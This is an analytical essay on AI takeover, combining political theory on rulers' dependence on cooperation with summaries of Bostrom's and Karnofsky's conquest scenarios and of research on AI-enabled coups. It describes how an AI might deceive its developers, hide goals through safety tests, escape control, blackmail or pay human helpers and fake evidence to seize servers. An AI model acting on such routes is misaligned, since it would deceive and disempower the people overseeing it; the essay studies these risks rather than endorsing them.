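# Force, persuasion and consent in AI takeover: whose agreement an AI would need to gain control over humanity

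## What control, force, persuasion and consent mean here

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over the decisions that shape civilisation, and humans cannot take that control back. The systems might use force, overpowering or disabling the people in their way, or persuasion, talking people into handing over control. They might also combine the two.

In a mixture, different people would end up in different positions. Suppose an AI system wants control, in the limited sense that it selects actions because they promote some goal and control would help with that goal. Some people hear its case and agree to help, others are deceived, others give in to its threats, and others resist whatever it tries. How many people can fall into each group without preventing it from gaining control depends on whose agreement it needs. If it needs the agreement of everyone alive,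 a single farmer who refuses can stop it. If it needs only forty people in the right jobs, the farmer's opinion hardly matters. If it needs nobody's agreement, the opinions of those forty hardly matter either.

### What humans would lose

One of the two conditions in the definition above is permanence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and also lack, for good, any realistic means of restoring it. A government that lets software run the power grid for a winter, and can take the job back in spring, has delegated the work without losing control.

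The other condition is that the AI gains what humans lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It points out that humans could lose this ability through disruption alone, without any AI acquiring it, which would be a different kind of disaster. Humans can also lose control without an AI working against them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss, in which systems circumvent or oppose human oversight, from passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure.

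In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes three things that a takeover could do to people. One is domination, which is illegitimate power over someone. Power over a person is, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Such power can be benign, as in an example Bales borrows of an honourable basketball coach who sets the training and picks the positions with the team's consent and for the players' good. He mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, though he thinks it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests or without regard to them. On one well-known view, being able to use power in this way is enough for domination, so an AI could dominate people without ever issuing an order.

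Incapacitation means that people lose the power to build decent lives, which include food, shelter, friendship and meaningful activity. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes, whether humans had exercised it by voting or through the whims of one dictator.

AI systems can gain power over humans without incapacitating them or making their lives worse. In one of Bales's scenarios, humans keep most of Earth's resources and live well while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. No humans are incapacitated, but they have no say in most of what happens. An AI that grew rich and hired people would also have power over them, and it might improve their daily lives.

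Of the three, disenfranchisement is the closest to takeover as defined here, but the two differ in one case. An AI might leave humans in office and able to vote, but shape what they believe and want. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement, though he says it raises similar issues. The case is hard to leave out of a discussion of persuasion, because if an AI reliably determines what ministers and voters prefer, and they cannot escape its influence, it controls their decisions.

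### Power over people and power to do things

Power can mean domination over others, or it can mean the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions. Domination has a loser by definition, but one person can gain the capacity to act without anybody losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gets wealth and new options, and so, in a different way, do the patients. Bales shows that a common-sense argument for human disempowerment uses "power" in both senses. The argument is that AI systems will gain power, and that whenever one party gains power another loses it, so humans will lose it. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, energy and computing help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek the capacity to act, but it does not by itself imply anything about ruling people.

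With extra premises, it might follow that an AI would seek power over humans, either because it wants their labour or because people left to themselves might switch it off or build a rival. It could also harm them without ruling them, by taking resources they need or remaking the world in ways that suit them badly. How far any of this goes depends heavily on the scope of the AI's goals. A trading system that aims only to give advice on one stock within the next minute needs very little, while one that aims to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no time limit, could find a use for nearly everything. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether future systems will have such sweeping goals, and he finds the existing case for radical disempowerment speculative.

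Bales adds a complication that bears on how many people an AI would need. He argues that an AI would have an incentive to control people only within a middle range of capability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weaker system could not gain power over humans. A stronger one could do all its own work and would have nothing to fear from anyone, so it would have little reason to want such power, though it might still take the resources. There may never be a real system in the middle range.

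### From argument to force

To say who has "agreed" to something, we need to distinguish the ways of getting people to act. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation (unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances). It then divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. This report adds payment and physical force. Suppose a technician on the night shift can cut the power to the data centre where an AI system runs, and the system's goal requires her to leave it on. The system could try any of these methods on her.

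The AI might use rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons. It truthfully shows her that the same machines dispatch the city's ambulances, which a shutdown tonight would strand. She checks, confirms this, and leaves the power on. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

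The system might instead manipulate her. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output as output that exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. For example, the system might forge a note from her manager, or spend months acting as a confiding friend and then play on her guilt. The forged note is deception, a kind of manipulation that plants a false belief, but playing on her guilt may not involve any false belief. The system could even manipulate her with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of keeping someone off a plane by telling them about real, recent crashes.

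Payment gives people a new reason to act without changing their views. If the system offers the technician a year's salary to leave the switch alone, she may do so even though her view of the shutdown is the same. *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry by the philosopher Kiener, explains the usual contrast between offers and threats. An offer proposes to make people better off if they comply, while a threat proposes to make them worse off if they don't. Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on what it is compared with. Robert Nozick's example was a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the beating in return for a task. This is an offer compared with a normal day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Some philosophers also hold that a plain offer can coerce if refusing it would be unbearable, as when a rich man will pay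 for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. So payment gets closer to coercion, or exploitation, as the recipient gets more desperate.

Coercion in the clear case is a threat that leaves a person one acceptable choice. For example, the system has proof that the technician once falsified a safety inspection, and it threatens to send the proof to the police unless she leaves the power on. Force makes her decision irrelevant, as when the system locks the control-room door or disables the switch. Kiener treats both as types of coercion, "volitional" and "physical", but his own account gives a reason to separate them here. A threat, unlike physical force, requires the victim to act, so the victim can still refuse and take the consequences.

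The threat against the technician is blackmail, which is a borderline case. It consists entirely of words, so a chatbot could do it, and anyone who classifies methods by their medium will group it with persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues classify even purely verbal threats as coercion, and this seems right. The blackmailer only has to convince her that the threat is real, and she may still think that leaving the power on is a terrible idea. Under a test from Carroll and colleagues, people who know of the influence have been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they do not. The coerced person's reasoning is intact, and the threat depends on it, since she has to see that complying is her least bad option.

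An AI that is poor at changing minds might still be good at blackmail, so experiments that measure attitude change cannot establish what it could get people to do. Someone who complies under threat also remains an opponent and is likely to defect once the threat weakens, whereas a convinced supporter would stay.

Within persuasion, the line between manipulation and legitimate influence is even harder to draw. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and describe a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming the client about their body. Many accounts treat covertness as the distinguishing feature of manipulation, but others dispute that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. This disagreement matters a great deal for whether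 the technician consented, but little for predicting whether an AI would succeed, because both kinds of message may get her to leave the switch alone.

Writers on AI also use a coarser pair of terms from international relations, soft power and hard power. Soft power works through appeal, prestige and positive persuasion. An AI might exercise it through companion chatbots, media campaigns or even a religion. Hard power works through violence, threats and economic pressure. Deception can serve both kinds. In hard power, for example, armies use decoy tanks and blackmailers can bluff.

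### Consent and acquiescence

The power stays on in every version of the story, so an observer who saw only the switch could not tell the versions apart. The technician consented in only a few of them.

Consent is informed and free agreement. Manipulation tends to make agreement uninformed, and Carroll and colleagues note that people cannot consent to influence they are unaware of. Coercion can make agreement unfree, but not every threat does. Kiener observes that a threat to break someone's windows may be too slight to invalidate a contract, since the victim may have other ways out or could claim compensation later. The technician can accept payment and still consent if she is not desperate and knows what she is selling. If she believes she is only sparing a client some downtime, she has not agreed to what she is helping to bring about.

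Acquiescence requires much less than consent. It is the absence of resistance for any reason, including fear, ignorance, fatigue or a belief that resisting is pointless. Some philosophers count staying in a country as tacit consent to its government, which makes the distinction less sharp. Acquiescence also differs from active cooperation. A ruler may need a few people to cooperate and everyone else merely not to resist, and the same could be true of an AI seeking control.

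### Whose agreement, and how much of it

This leaves two questions that are easy to confuse: the causal question of whose agreement an AI would need to gain control, and the moral question of whose agreement would make its rule legitimate.

Political philosophers often distinguish a state's effective authority from its legitimate authority. On a widely held view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), a state has effective authority as long as its claim to rule meets "sufficient acquiescence", but legitimate authority only if it has the right to rule. Thomas Hobbes rejected this distinction. He held that people who promise to obey a power that threatens them create a sovereign just as legitimate as one they set up by agreement, provided it protects them. By that standard, an AI that conquered people and then kept them safe would apparently be legitimate.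 Joseph Raz argues that authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. A wise enough AI might meet that condition without anyone's consent. Its authority would be harder to justify under theories in the tradition of John Locke.

As for how many people must agree, there are four possible answers, and each carries a different picture of the danger.

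**Everyone** is a poor answer to the causal question of whose agreement an AI would need to take control. If it were right, one holdout could block a takeover, and the variety among people would protect them almost completely. David Hume objected to Locke that states have almost always arisen from violence, and those states managed to govern anyway. As a moral answer, "everyone" has serious defenders. Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without their own consent, and the contemporary philosopher John Simmons still requires actual consent before a particular state is legitimate. John Rawls asked for something weaker, a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as reasonable and rational, can endorse.

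**A majority.** Where elections or mass refusal decide who governs, an AI would have to win over most people or at least keep them from resisting. The evidence to watch would then be average effects in persuasion experiments and shifts in opinion polls. A majority vote has less moral weight than it seems to. In Locke's account, the majority binds dissenters because each of them first consented to join a body that decides by majority, so a vote to give an AI permanent control would bind them only if they had given that earlier consent.

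**A small set of key people.** The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* describes effective authority as resting on the beliefs of many subjects, or of "some important subset of them such as the officials of the state". An AI that needed only the subset could leave most of humanity unconvinced. The average person's response to its persuasion would then be a poor guide to whether it could gain control. A method that worked on one person in a hundred might be enough if the AI could choose whom to approach and replace those who refused. The same method might be useless if the few who mattered were unusually wary and hard to replace. Only those few could still stop the AI, and they might not know it. On a Lockean view, their consent would do almost nothing to legitimise its rule over everybody else.

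An AI would need **nobody's** agreement if it had what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that no one else can stop its holder. Differences between people would then protect no one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about rivalry between countries, uses a demanding definition in which the holder can get its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep that position indefinitely. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage depends on the period, since a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. For example, an AI able to wreck cities could still be vulnerable to retaliation.

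Whether anyone could get so far ahead is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI may improve too smoothly for any single step to give anyone such a lead, that military strength may depend mainly on having many weapons such as drones, and that followers can catch up partly by using the leader's models. The argument is about competing developers, but it would also apply to one AI system among several.

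A decisive strategic advantage is also a position, however its holder reached it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of reaching it through propaganda, manipulation and persuasion, without a physical attack or an economic lead. Even scenarios that involve force tend to assume that humans help at the start. Bales, for example, lists the claim that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems as important to the case for radical disempowerment. The number of people an AI needs could therefore be large while people still own, power and repair the machines it runs on, and fall as other machines take over that work. If people waited until the end to refuse, the AI might no longer need them.

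## Why rulers have needed cooperation, and what automation changes

Political writers have argued for centuries that no ruler governs by force alone. Someone has to carry the weapons, collect the taxes and guard the prisoners, and those people can refuse. An AI that relied on people for the same work would have the same weakness. Whether machines could remove that weakness depends on what rulers have needed people for.

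Étienne de La Boétie was probably sixteen or eighteen when he wrote *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which did not appear in full in French until 1576, after his death. It amazed him that one man could mistreat a hundred thousand people when they could free themselves without a fight, just by ceasing to serve him. He thought habit was part of the explanation, because the first generation submits to force but later generations obey willingly, having never known anything else. The rest of his explanation was that many people profit from the tyranny. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear and share his plunder, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand more get promotions and provinces to govern. La Boétie argued that these people, rather than the cavalry, keep the tyrant in power.

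The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so the few who govern have only "opinion" to support them. By opinion he meant people's beliefs that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that owners have a right to their property. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but had to lead his mamluks, the soldiers who enforced his rule, "like men, by their opinion".

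Hume also explained why a tyrant cannot rule by fear alone. Acting by himself, he can physically hurt very few people. Any further power he has rests on what his subjects believe, or on what each presumes the others believe. A guard who privately despises the ruler may still obey because he expects the guard next to him to obey.

In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), the political theorist Hannah Arendt drew the distinction that matters most for machines. She used "power" for what people have when they act together, and "violence" for what they do with tools. Power needs numbers, but violence can do without them up to a point. A government's advantage in weapons over its citizens lasts only as long as its soldiers follow orders. In the Hungarian Revolution, she noted, weapons changed hands within a few hours. Even a totalitarian ruler needs secret police and informers. Slave owners, whose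 slaves outnumbered them, relied more on solidarity with one another than on better weapons.

Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance, turned the argument into a strategy. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, people who help, their skills, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on cooperation, so people can cut them off by withdrawing it. In *From Dictatorship to Democracy*, Sharp retells a fourteenth-century Chinese fable about an old man who makes monkeys gather fruit for him and flogs those who bring too little. One night the monkeys tear down their stockade and leave, and the old man starves.

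These writers claimed only that a ruler needs active cooperation from some people and acquiescence from most of the others. A few thousand holdouts scattered among the population do not threaten him. Hume thought a government very secure if belief in its usefulness prevailed either among people generally or "among those who have the force in their hands". Sharp accepted that one section of the population often stays loyal and punishes the rest. He also thought that subjects without independent organisations can rarely resist together, so a unified ruling minority can deal with them one by one.

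The argument that rulers depend on cooperation can become circular, because someone can always explain a regime's fall by saying that people withdrew their cooperation, and its survival by saying that they didn't withdraw enough. Arendt accepted that the argument had limits. She thought Gandhi's campaign against British rule in India would have ended in "massacre and submission" if he had faced Stalin or Hitler, and that violence can always destroy power but never create it. Sharp was bolder and denied that the side with the greater capacity for violence necessarily wins. The theory alone cannot settle whether he was right, so his claim has to be tested against past campaigns.

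### The price of a loyal few

Selectorate theory, a modern counterpart to La Boétie's account of the six men and their six hundred clients, is about how many supporters a ruler needs and what the ruler must give them. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the selectorate as everyone with some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters, and the winning coalition as the part of the selectorate whose support keeps the ruler in office. If members of the coalition defect and the ruler cannot quickly replace them, the ruler loses office.

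When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union, the selectorate included nearly the whole electorate, since almost any citizen had a tiny chance of rising to prominence, but the coalition was much smaller. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but he depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan.

Rulers can reward supporters with public goods, such as roads and courts, which benefit everybody, or with private goods, such as monopolies and permission to take bribes, which go only to the coalition. *Political Life Cycles*, by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, presents a more recent version of the theory, in which the ruler spends *pg* + *Wz*, where *g* is the amount of public goods, *p* is their price, *W* is the size of the coalition, and *z* is the private reward each member receives. If *p* is 1,000 coins,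 a unit of public goods costs 1,000 coins however large the coalition is, but giving each member one coin's worth of private goods costs 10 coins for a coalition of ten and 100,000 for a coalition of a hundred thousand. As the coalition grows, public goods therefore become the cheaper way to reward it.

Supporters stay loyal largely because they might not get a place under the next ruler. As a simplified example, suppose a ruler has an income of 1,000,000 coins, a selectorate of 10,000 people and a coalition of 100. A rival could promise 10,000 coins to each of his own 100 supporters. But if he chooses them at random from the selectorate, anyone who defects to him has a 1 in 100 chance of a place, so defecting is worth 100 coins on average. The ruler can keep each member of his coalition by paying slightly more than that, which costs him about 10,000 coins in total, or 1% of his income.

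Suppose instead that he needs a coalition of 5,000. The rival can promise each member only 200 coins, but a defector has an even chance of getting them, so each member's loyalty again costs the ruler 100 coins. Paying all 5,000 takes half his income. In this simple version, his total bill is his income multiplied by the coalition's share of the selectorate. A ruler therefore does best with a small coalition drawn from a very large pool of substitutes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion and use it to explain why autocrats like rigged elections in which everyone can vote.

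In the model by Melnick and colleagues, loyalty also grows with time. A new ruler does not yet know which supporters he trusts, so he has to pay them well to offset their fear of being dropped. Those who survive the early purges can expect to stay, so they will defend him for less. If the masses revolt, the coalition chooses whether to suppress the revolt or let it succeed.

The theory is more useful for explaining rulers' incentives than for counting how many people they need. Its proponents concede that the sizes of the two groups are difficult to estimate, and their index is crude. Gorbachev's Soviet Union in 1990 has a coalition score of 0.75, the same as the United States generally has before Ulysses Grant's presidency. The theory is also little help in understanding people such as power-station workers, who are essential as a group even though a ruler can easily replace any one of them.

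### Machines that do not refuse

Arendt herself wrote that only robot soldiers could overturn the dependence of violence on power, because they might let one man with a pushbutton destroy whomever he pleased. In 1969 she quoted a prediction, which proved far too early, that such machines would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years".

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops the exception in detail. It considers future AI that is better than the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, and can run robots to replace soldiers and manual workers. Today even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce, and people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on them. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI could replace those people with systems loyal to him alone.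 If citizens went on strike, machines could do their jobs. Once secure, he could replace even the allies who had helped him.

Machines could supply the helpers, skills and means of punishment on Sharp's list, and enough of them could also do much of the material production. They would not make anyone believe that the ruler had a right to rule, but he would need that belief less. Sharp wrote that disobedience thwarts a ruler in proportion to the number of people who disobey, the number of institutions that join them, and how much he depends on them. If he does not depend on them at all, a strike gives them no leverage, however many people join it.

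Rulers' need for money could matter as much as their need for soldiers. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that the source of government revenue partly determines whether leaders appease potential revolutionaries or suppress their freedoms. Forethought compares AI to oil. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable than those that tax their citizens, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might also be less accountable.

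AI does not have to obey leaders unconditionally. Davidson and his co-authors expect pressure on developers to build systems that follow the law, especially for armies and governments. They worry that a head of state could still push for personal control, for example by citing his authority as commander-in-chief during a crisis with a rival power. Their remedies include systems that refuse to help with coups, and military command structures in which no one person controls enough machines to carry one out. These safeguards would restore the dependence on other people that automation removes. But they might fail, because an ambitious leader would have a strong incentive to weaken them first.

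### An army of 100,000, mostly machines

Suppose a state needs 100,000 armed enforcers to control its population, and it replaces 90% of them with machines. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes for simplicity that one machine does the work of one person. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told the podcaster Daniel Filan that in reality there might be hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, and that keeping all of it loyal to one person could be a hard engineering problem.

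Suppose a ruler has 100,000 human enforcers and replaces 90,000 of them with machines that do the same work. Before the change, he would have lost half his force if half the enforcers had refused to fire on a crowd. Now he would keep 90% of it even if all 10,000 remaining humans refused.

But the machines need people too. Suppose each technician looks after 30 machines, so the ruler needs 3,000 technicians, and another 300 engineers maintain the software and hold the codes that authorise orders. Together with the remaining enforcers, the ruler now relies directly on 13,300 people. He also relies on whoever supplies the electricity, chips and spare parts. These suppliers could outnumber the soldiers he ever had, and many might not know that their work supports the army.

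A soldier's refusal takes effect as soon as he gets the order, but a technician's can take weeks. Suppose a ruler has 90,000 machines, and each stops working unless it is serviced every 30 days. If all the technicians walk out at once, about 3,000 machines stop each day. After a week the ruler still has 69,000, which may be enough to seize the capital and arrest the opposition. After a month he has none. The technicians could therefore prevent an occupation lasting years, but not a coup that takes a weekend. The engineers might be able to stop every machine within minutes by cancelling the codes.

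How much influence these people have also depends on how easily the ruler can replace them. If the 3,000 technicians come from a pool of 300,000 mechanics, any who strike can expect to be replaced. The engineers may be harder to replace. If only 400 people understand the system and the ruler needs 300 of them, an engineer who defects has a good chance of a place under the next ruler. Selectorate theory predicts that such people will be expensive and not very loyal, so a ruler might have more trouble with 300 engineers than with thousands of guards.

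The people who keep automated weapons running might also be less inclined to refuse. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz acknowledges that people must build, program and maintain drones, so no tyrant is fully autonomous. But he argues that programmers and electricians can justify their jobs far more easily than people who arrest and kill dissenters. This seems right, because a technician who changes a drone's battery may not know what the drone will be used for and can easily avoid asking.

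The ruler could also threaten the technicians. Hume thought fear could only be a secondary support for government, because the people who frighten everyone else must themselves be led by opinion. Machines weaken that argument. If obedient machines guard the technicians, the ruler can rely on fear without first persuading human guards. He might still get poor work, since frightened experts can deliberately make mistakes that are hard to detect. Sharp thought that rulers need more than grudging compliance from their helpers, and this is especially true of skilled repairs. The ruler's dependence on human workers ends only when machines can also do the repairs, make the parts and run the power stations, or when he has stockpiled enough to last until they can.

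A ruler may need far less than 90% automation to carry out a coup, as opposed to keeping control in the long term. Davidson suggested to Filan that 10% of military systems could be enough if they were secretly loyal to one person and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. The same might work with 10,000 loyal machines and 90,000 human soldiers who stay in their barracks. Each soldier may hold back because he thinks the others have accepted the new ruler, and military coups have often exploited this kind of uncertainty. The ruler would need the soldiers to acquiesce but not to help, because the machines would carry out the coup.

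### When the AI rules for itself

So far the ruler has been a human. If an AI system sought control for itself, it would still need someone or something to do the physical work. Hume's remark about the tyrant's body applies even more strongly to an AI, since software has no physical force until it controls equipment. Until other machines can run and repair that equipment, people can refuse to cooperate with an AI, as they can with a dictator.

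An AI would lack some of a human ruler's advantages. A president can openly demand that military machines obey him and claim that the law supports him. An AI holds no office, so it would have to act through a person who does, hack the machines, or hide its aims until people put it in charge of the machines.

It may be harder for an AI to hide its own aims than for a person to hide a loyalty they have secretly planted in one. Davidson expects secret loyalties to human leaders to become feasible before AIs can scheme successfully for their own ends. A company leader could use a million AI systems to teach a new model how to pass every safety test, while an AI with its own hidden goal would have to work out for itself how to pass the tests and when to act.

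An AI ruler, like a human one, would also need its machines to obey. If its army ran on systems with different goals, it might have to offer them something to build a winning coalition. Copies of a single system might cooperate without being offered anything, but only if they shared the same goals, including goals about who should be in charge. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers, so that one developer's compromised systems could not carry out a coup alone. The same precaution would help against an AI acting for itself, unless the systems could make a deal with one another.

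An AI's human helpers would have good reason to distrust its promises. In the model by Melnick and colleagues, supporters become more secure the longer they serve, because the ruler has already removed the people he dislikes. An AI's helpers would instead become less secure as automation continued, because every job that machines learned to do would make them easier to discard. A human dictator's allies would face the same danger if he had loyal machines. Helpers who saw this coming should demand a great deal in advance or refuse altogether. But people may not see it coming, or may not know that they are working for an AI, and someone who expects a colleague to accept the offer may decide to take the money first.

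The biggest difference between human rulers and an AI may be what they want from people. Most human rulers want taxes, labour or recognition, which require a functioning society. Arendt's claim that violence cannot create power is a serious problem for anyone who wants to govern, but it matters much less to an AI that only wants people to stop interfering. Such an AI could tolerate a disorganised and unproductive population, provided that its own machines kept running. The old arguments explain why tyrants have needed cooperative subjects, but they give much weaker grounds for thinking that an AI would need subjects at all.

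An AI could also let a human ruler remove the obstacles to its takeover. Davidson and his co-authors point out that someone might stage a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, and hold power until those systems took it from him. Davidson told Filan that it would be unwise for him to put the systems in charge of a robot army if he knew they had other goals. But if he wrongly believed them loyal, he would be making an AI takeover easier. By the time the AI turned on him, he might already have replaced the soldiers and officials who could have refused to help it, and it would have needed to deceive only him and the few people able to check its loyalty.

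## Arguments that an AI could take control by force

An AI that controlled enough machines could ignore what people wanted, but software starts out with no machines of its own. Anyone who argues that an AI could conquer humanity has to explain how software in a data centre would gain control of a force that nobody could resist. There are two main explanations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed one in 2014 that relies on an AI far more capable than people. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs about as capable as people would be enough if there were a great many of them.

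### Weapons that no army could match

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers" in fields such as strategy, hacking, manipulating people, making money and inventing technology. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI with the technology superpower would therefore be better at inventing than all the world's laboratories and defence ministries combined.

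In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that gradually becomes useful for improving itself and eventually does most of that work. Each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Bostrom calls the resulting rapid rise an intelligence explosion, during which the AI could acquire any superpowers it still lacked. In the covert phase that follows, the AI works out a long-term plan and pretends to be friendly so that its developers don't switch it off. If necessary, it escapes from their control. Once it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to hide, it carries out the plan openly, using weapons that are cheap and quick to build but can overpower human armies.

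The last step is hard to dispute because it follows largely from the definition of a superpower. An AI that is better at developing weapons than everybody else combined can probably beat everybody else's army. People disagree about whether one AI could get that far ahead before people stopped it or a rival caught up. Bostrom draws his conclusion only for an AI that has no intellectual peers and faces no effective safety measures that people arranged in advance.

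An AI that designed an excellent weapon would still need materials and a factory to build it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, expects physical infrastructure to be the main bottleneck once AI in data centres matches human abilities. He also expects a very fast economic transformation to remove that bottleneck, but until then people would have to do much of the building.

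In Bostrom's scenario, the AI therefore needs people mainly during the covert phase, and no longer needs their help by the time it uses its weapons. During the covert phase, its developers have to keep it running, which they do because it has deceived them. It might also manipulate other people or make human allies rich.

### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky wrote the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* to show that the danger does not depend on superintelligence. He defines defeat literally, as an outcome in which AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AIs want this and coordinate to achieve it, and asks only whether they would succeed.

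Karnofsky takes his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power human-level AI might require. They are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. He assumes that developers create the first human-level AI around 2036, that training it takes about 10^30 FLOP, and that running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the training total by the running rate gives 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, of running time. The developer could therefore use the computing power that trained the AI to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

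That would be more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. It would also be 5–10% of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky put at about 5 billion. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, which might quickly bring their number into the billions.

The result is only as reliable as the assumed ratio between the computing power needed for training and for running a copy. If running a copy took ten times as much computing power and the amount needed for training stayed the same, there would be about 30 million copies. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, but he notes that her central assumptions taken together would produce a higher total than his.

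In 2026 the number of AI "workers" is still well below Karnofsky's figure. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough hardware for tens of millions, but only on a narrow set of tasks. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimated 6.8 million for the whole world, based partly on what customers were paying for AI. It counts 40 hours of work a week as one employee, whereas Karnofsky's copies run day and night. These rough estimates differ so widely that neither deserves much confidence.

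The growth rates are more favourable to his argument. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year. If the whole industry matched both rates for one year, it could buy about 50 times as much AI work of today's quality, and 6.8 million workers would become roughly 350 million. That figure is probably too high, since much of the spending goes on training new models and the best models cost more than older ones, but Karnofsky's headcount no longer looks far-fetched.

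His argument also depends on how capable the workers are. His AI can do anything a remote worker can do, whereas Denain and colleagues counted workers that could do only a narrow set of tasks. A hundred million workers who are brilliant at some tasks and unreliable at others would be a huge economic force, but they might be poor at running a secret war.

### Human allies

Karnofsky accepts that if everyone realised what was happening, they could make a takeover harder by shutting down or attacking the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need property that was safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters".

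The AIs in his scenario could get human allies to provide the headquarters. They might deceive, manipulate or blackmail people, or sincerely tell them that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities would find it hard to recognise the headquarters. The AIs might also threaten political leaders or the heads of AI companies, or make a deal with a government. Once the AIs could do enough damage in return, other countries might hesitate to attack the headquarters, as they do with many small states today.

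In Karnofsky's account of conquest by force, AIs start by persuading or coercing a few people. He does not estimate how many, but a modest amount of property could house a very large population of AIs. In one variant, the AIs need no allies at first. They take over a company's servers while faking evidence that they are still working for it, which succeeds as long as the company's staff don't notice.

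Many more people would help without meaning to. Karnofsky expects companies to put AIs to work throughout the economy, possibly including robots and weapons, because it is profitable. The AIs would mostly behave well until they saw a chance to win together, much as revolutionaries avoid hopeless attacks on the government. There might be warning signs, but civil wars also have warning signs and can still break out very quickly.

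Deploying fewer AIs would not necessarily prevent this. If people restricted human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, the rest would be what Karnofsky's colleague Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI with a few human allies could rent some of those computers, run copies of itself on them and use the copies' earnings to rent more.

### Would an AI do better by trading?

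Even an AI that could use force might have better options. Countries sometimes seize what others produce, but they also buy it, and Bales points out that buying can be better for purely selfish reasons. War is expensive even for the winner, and the attacker may lose. An AI that attacked people would give them a reason to shut it down, and they would use any other AIs they controlled against it. Those AIs could reduce the attacker's advantage even if they were less capable. If several powerful AIs were competing, people could also ally with some against the others.

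Trade might also make people less dangerous to an AI, since both sides would lose by fighting. Bales cites research on human wars which found that trade between two countries lowers the risk of war between them, but that trade with many countries can raise it, because each partner becomes easier to replace. He suggests that trade might do most to keep the peace in a world with only one advanced AI. Competition among many AIs would offer people more potential allies, but it could also weaken the protection they get from trade, because each AI could trade with other AIs instead.

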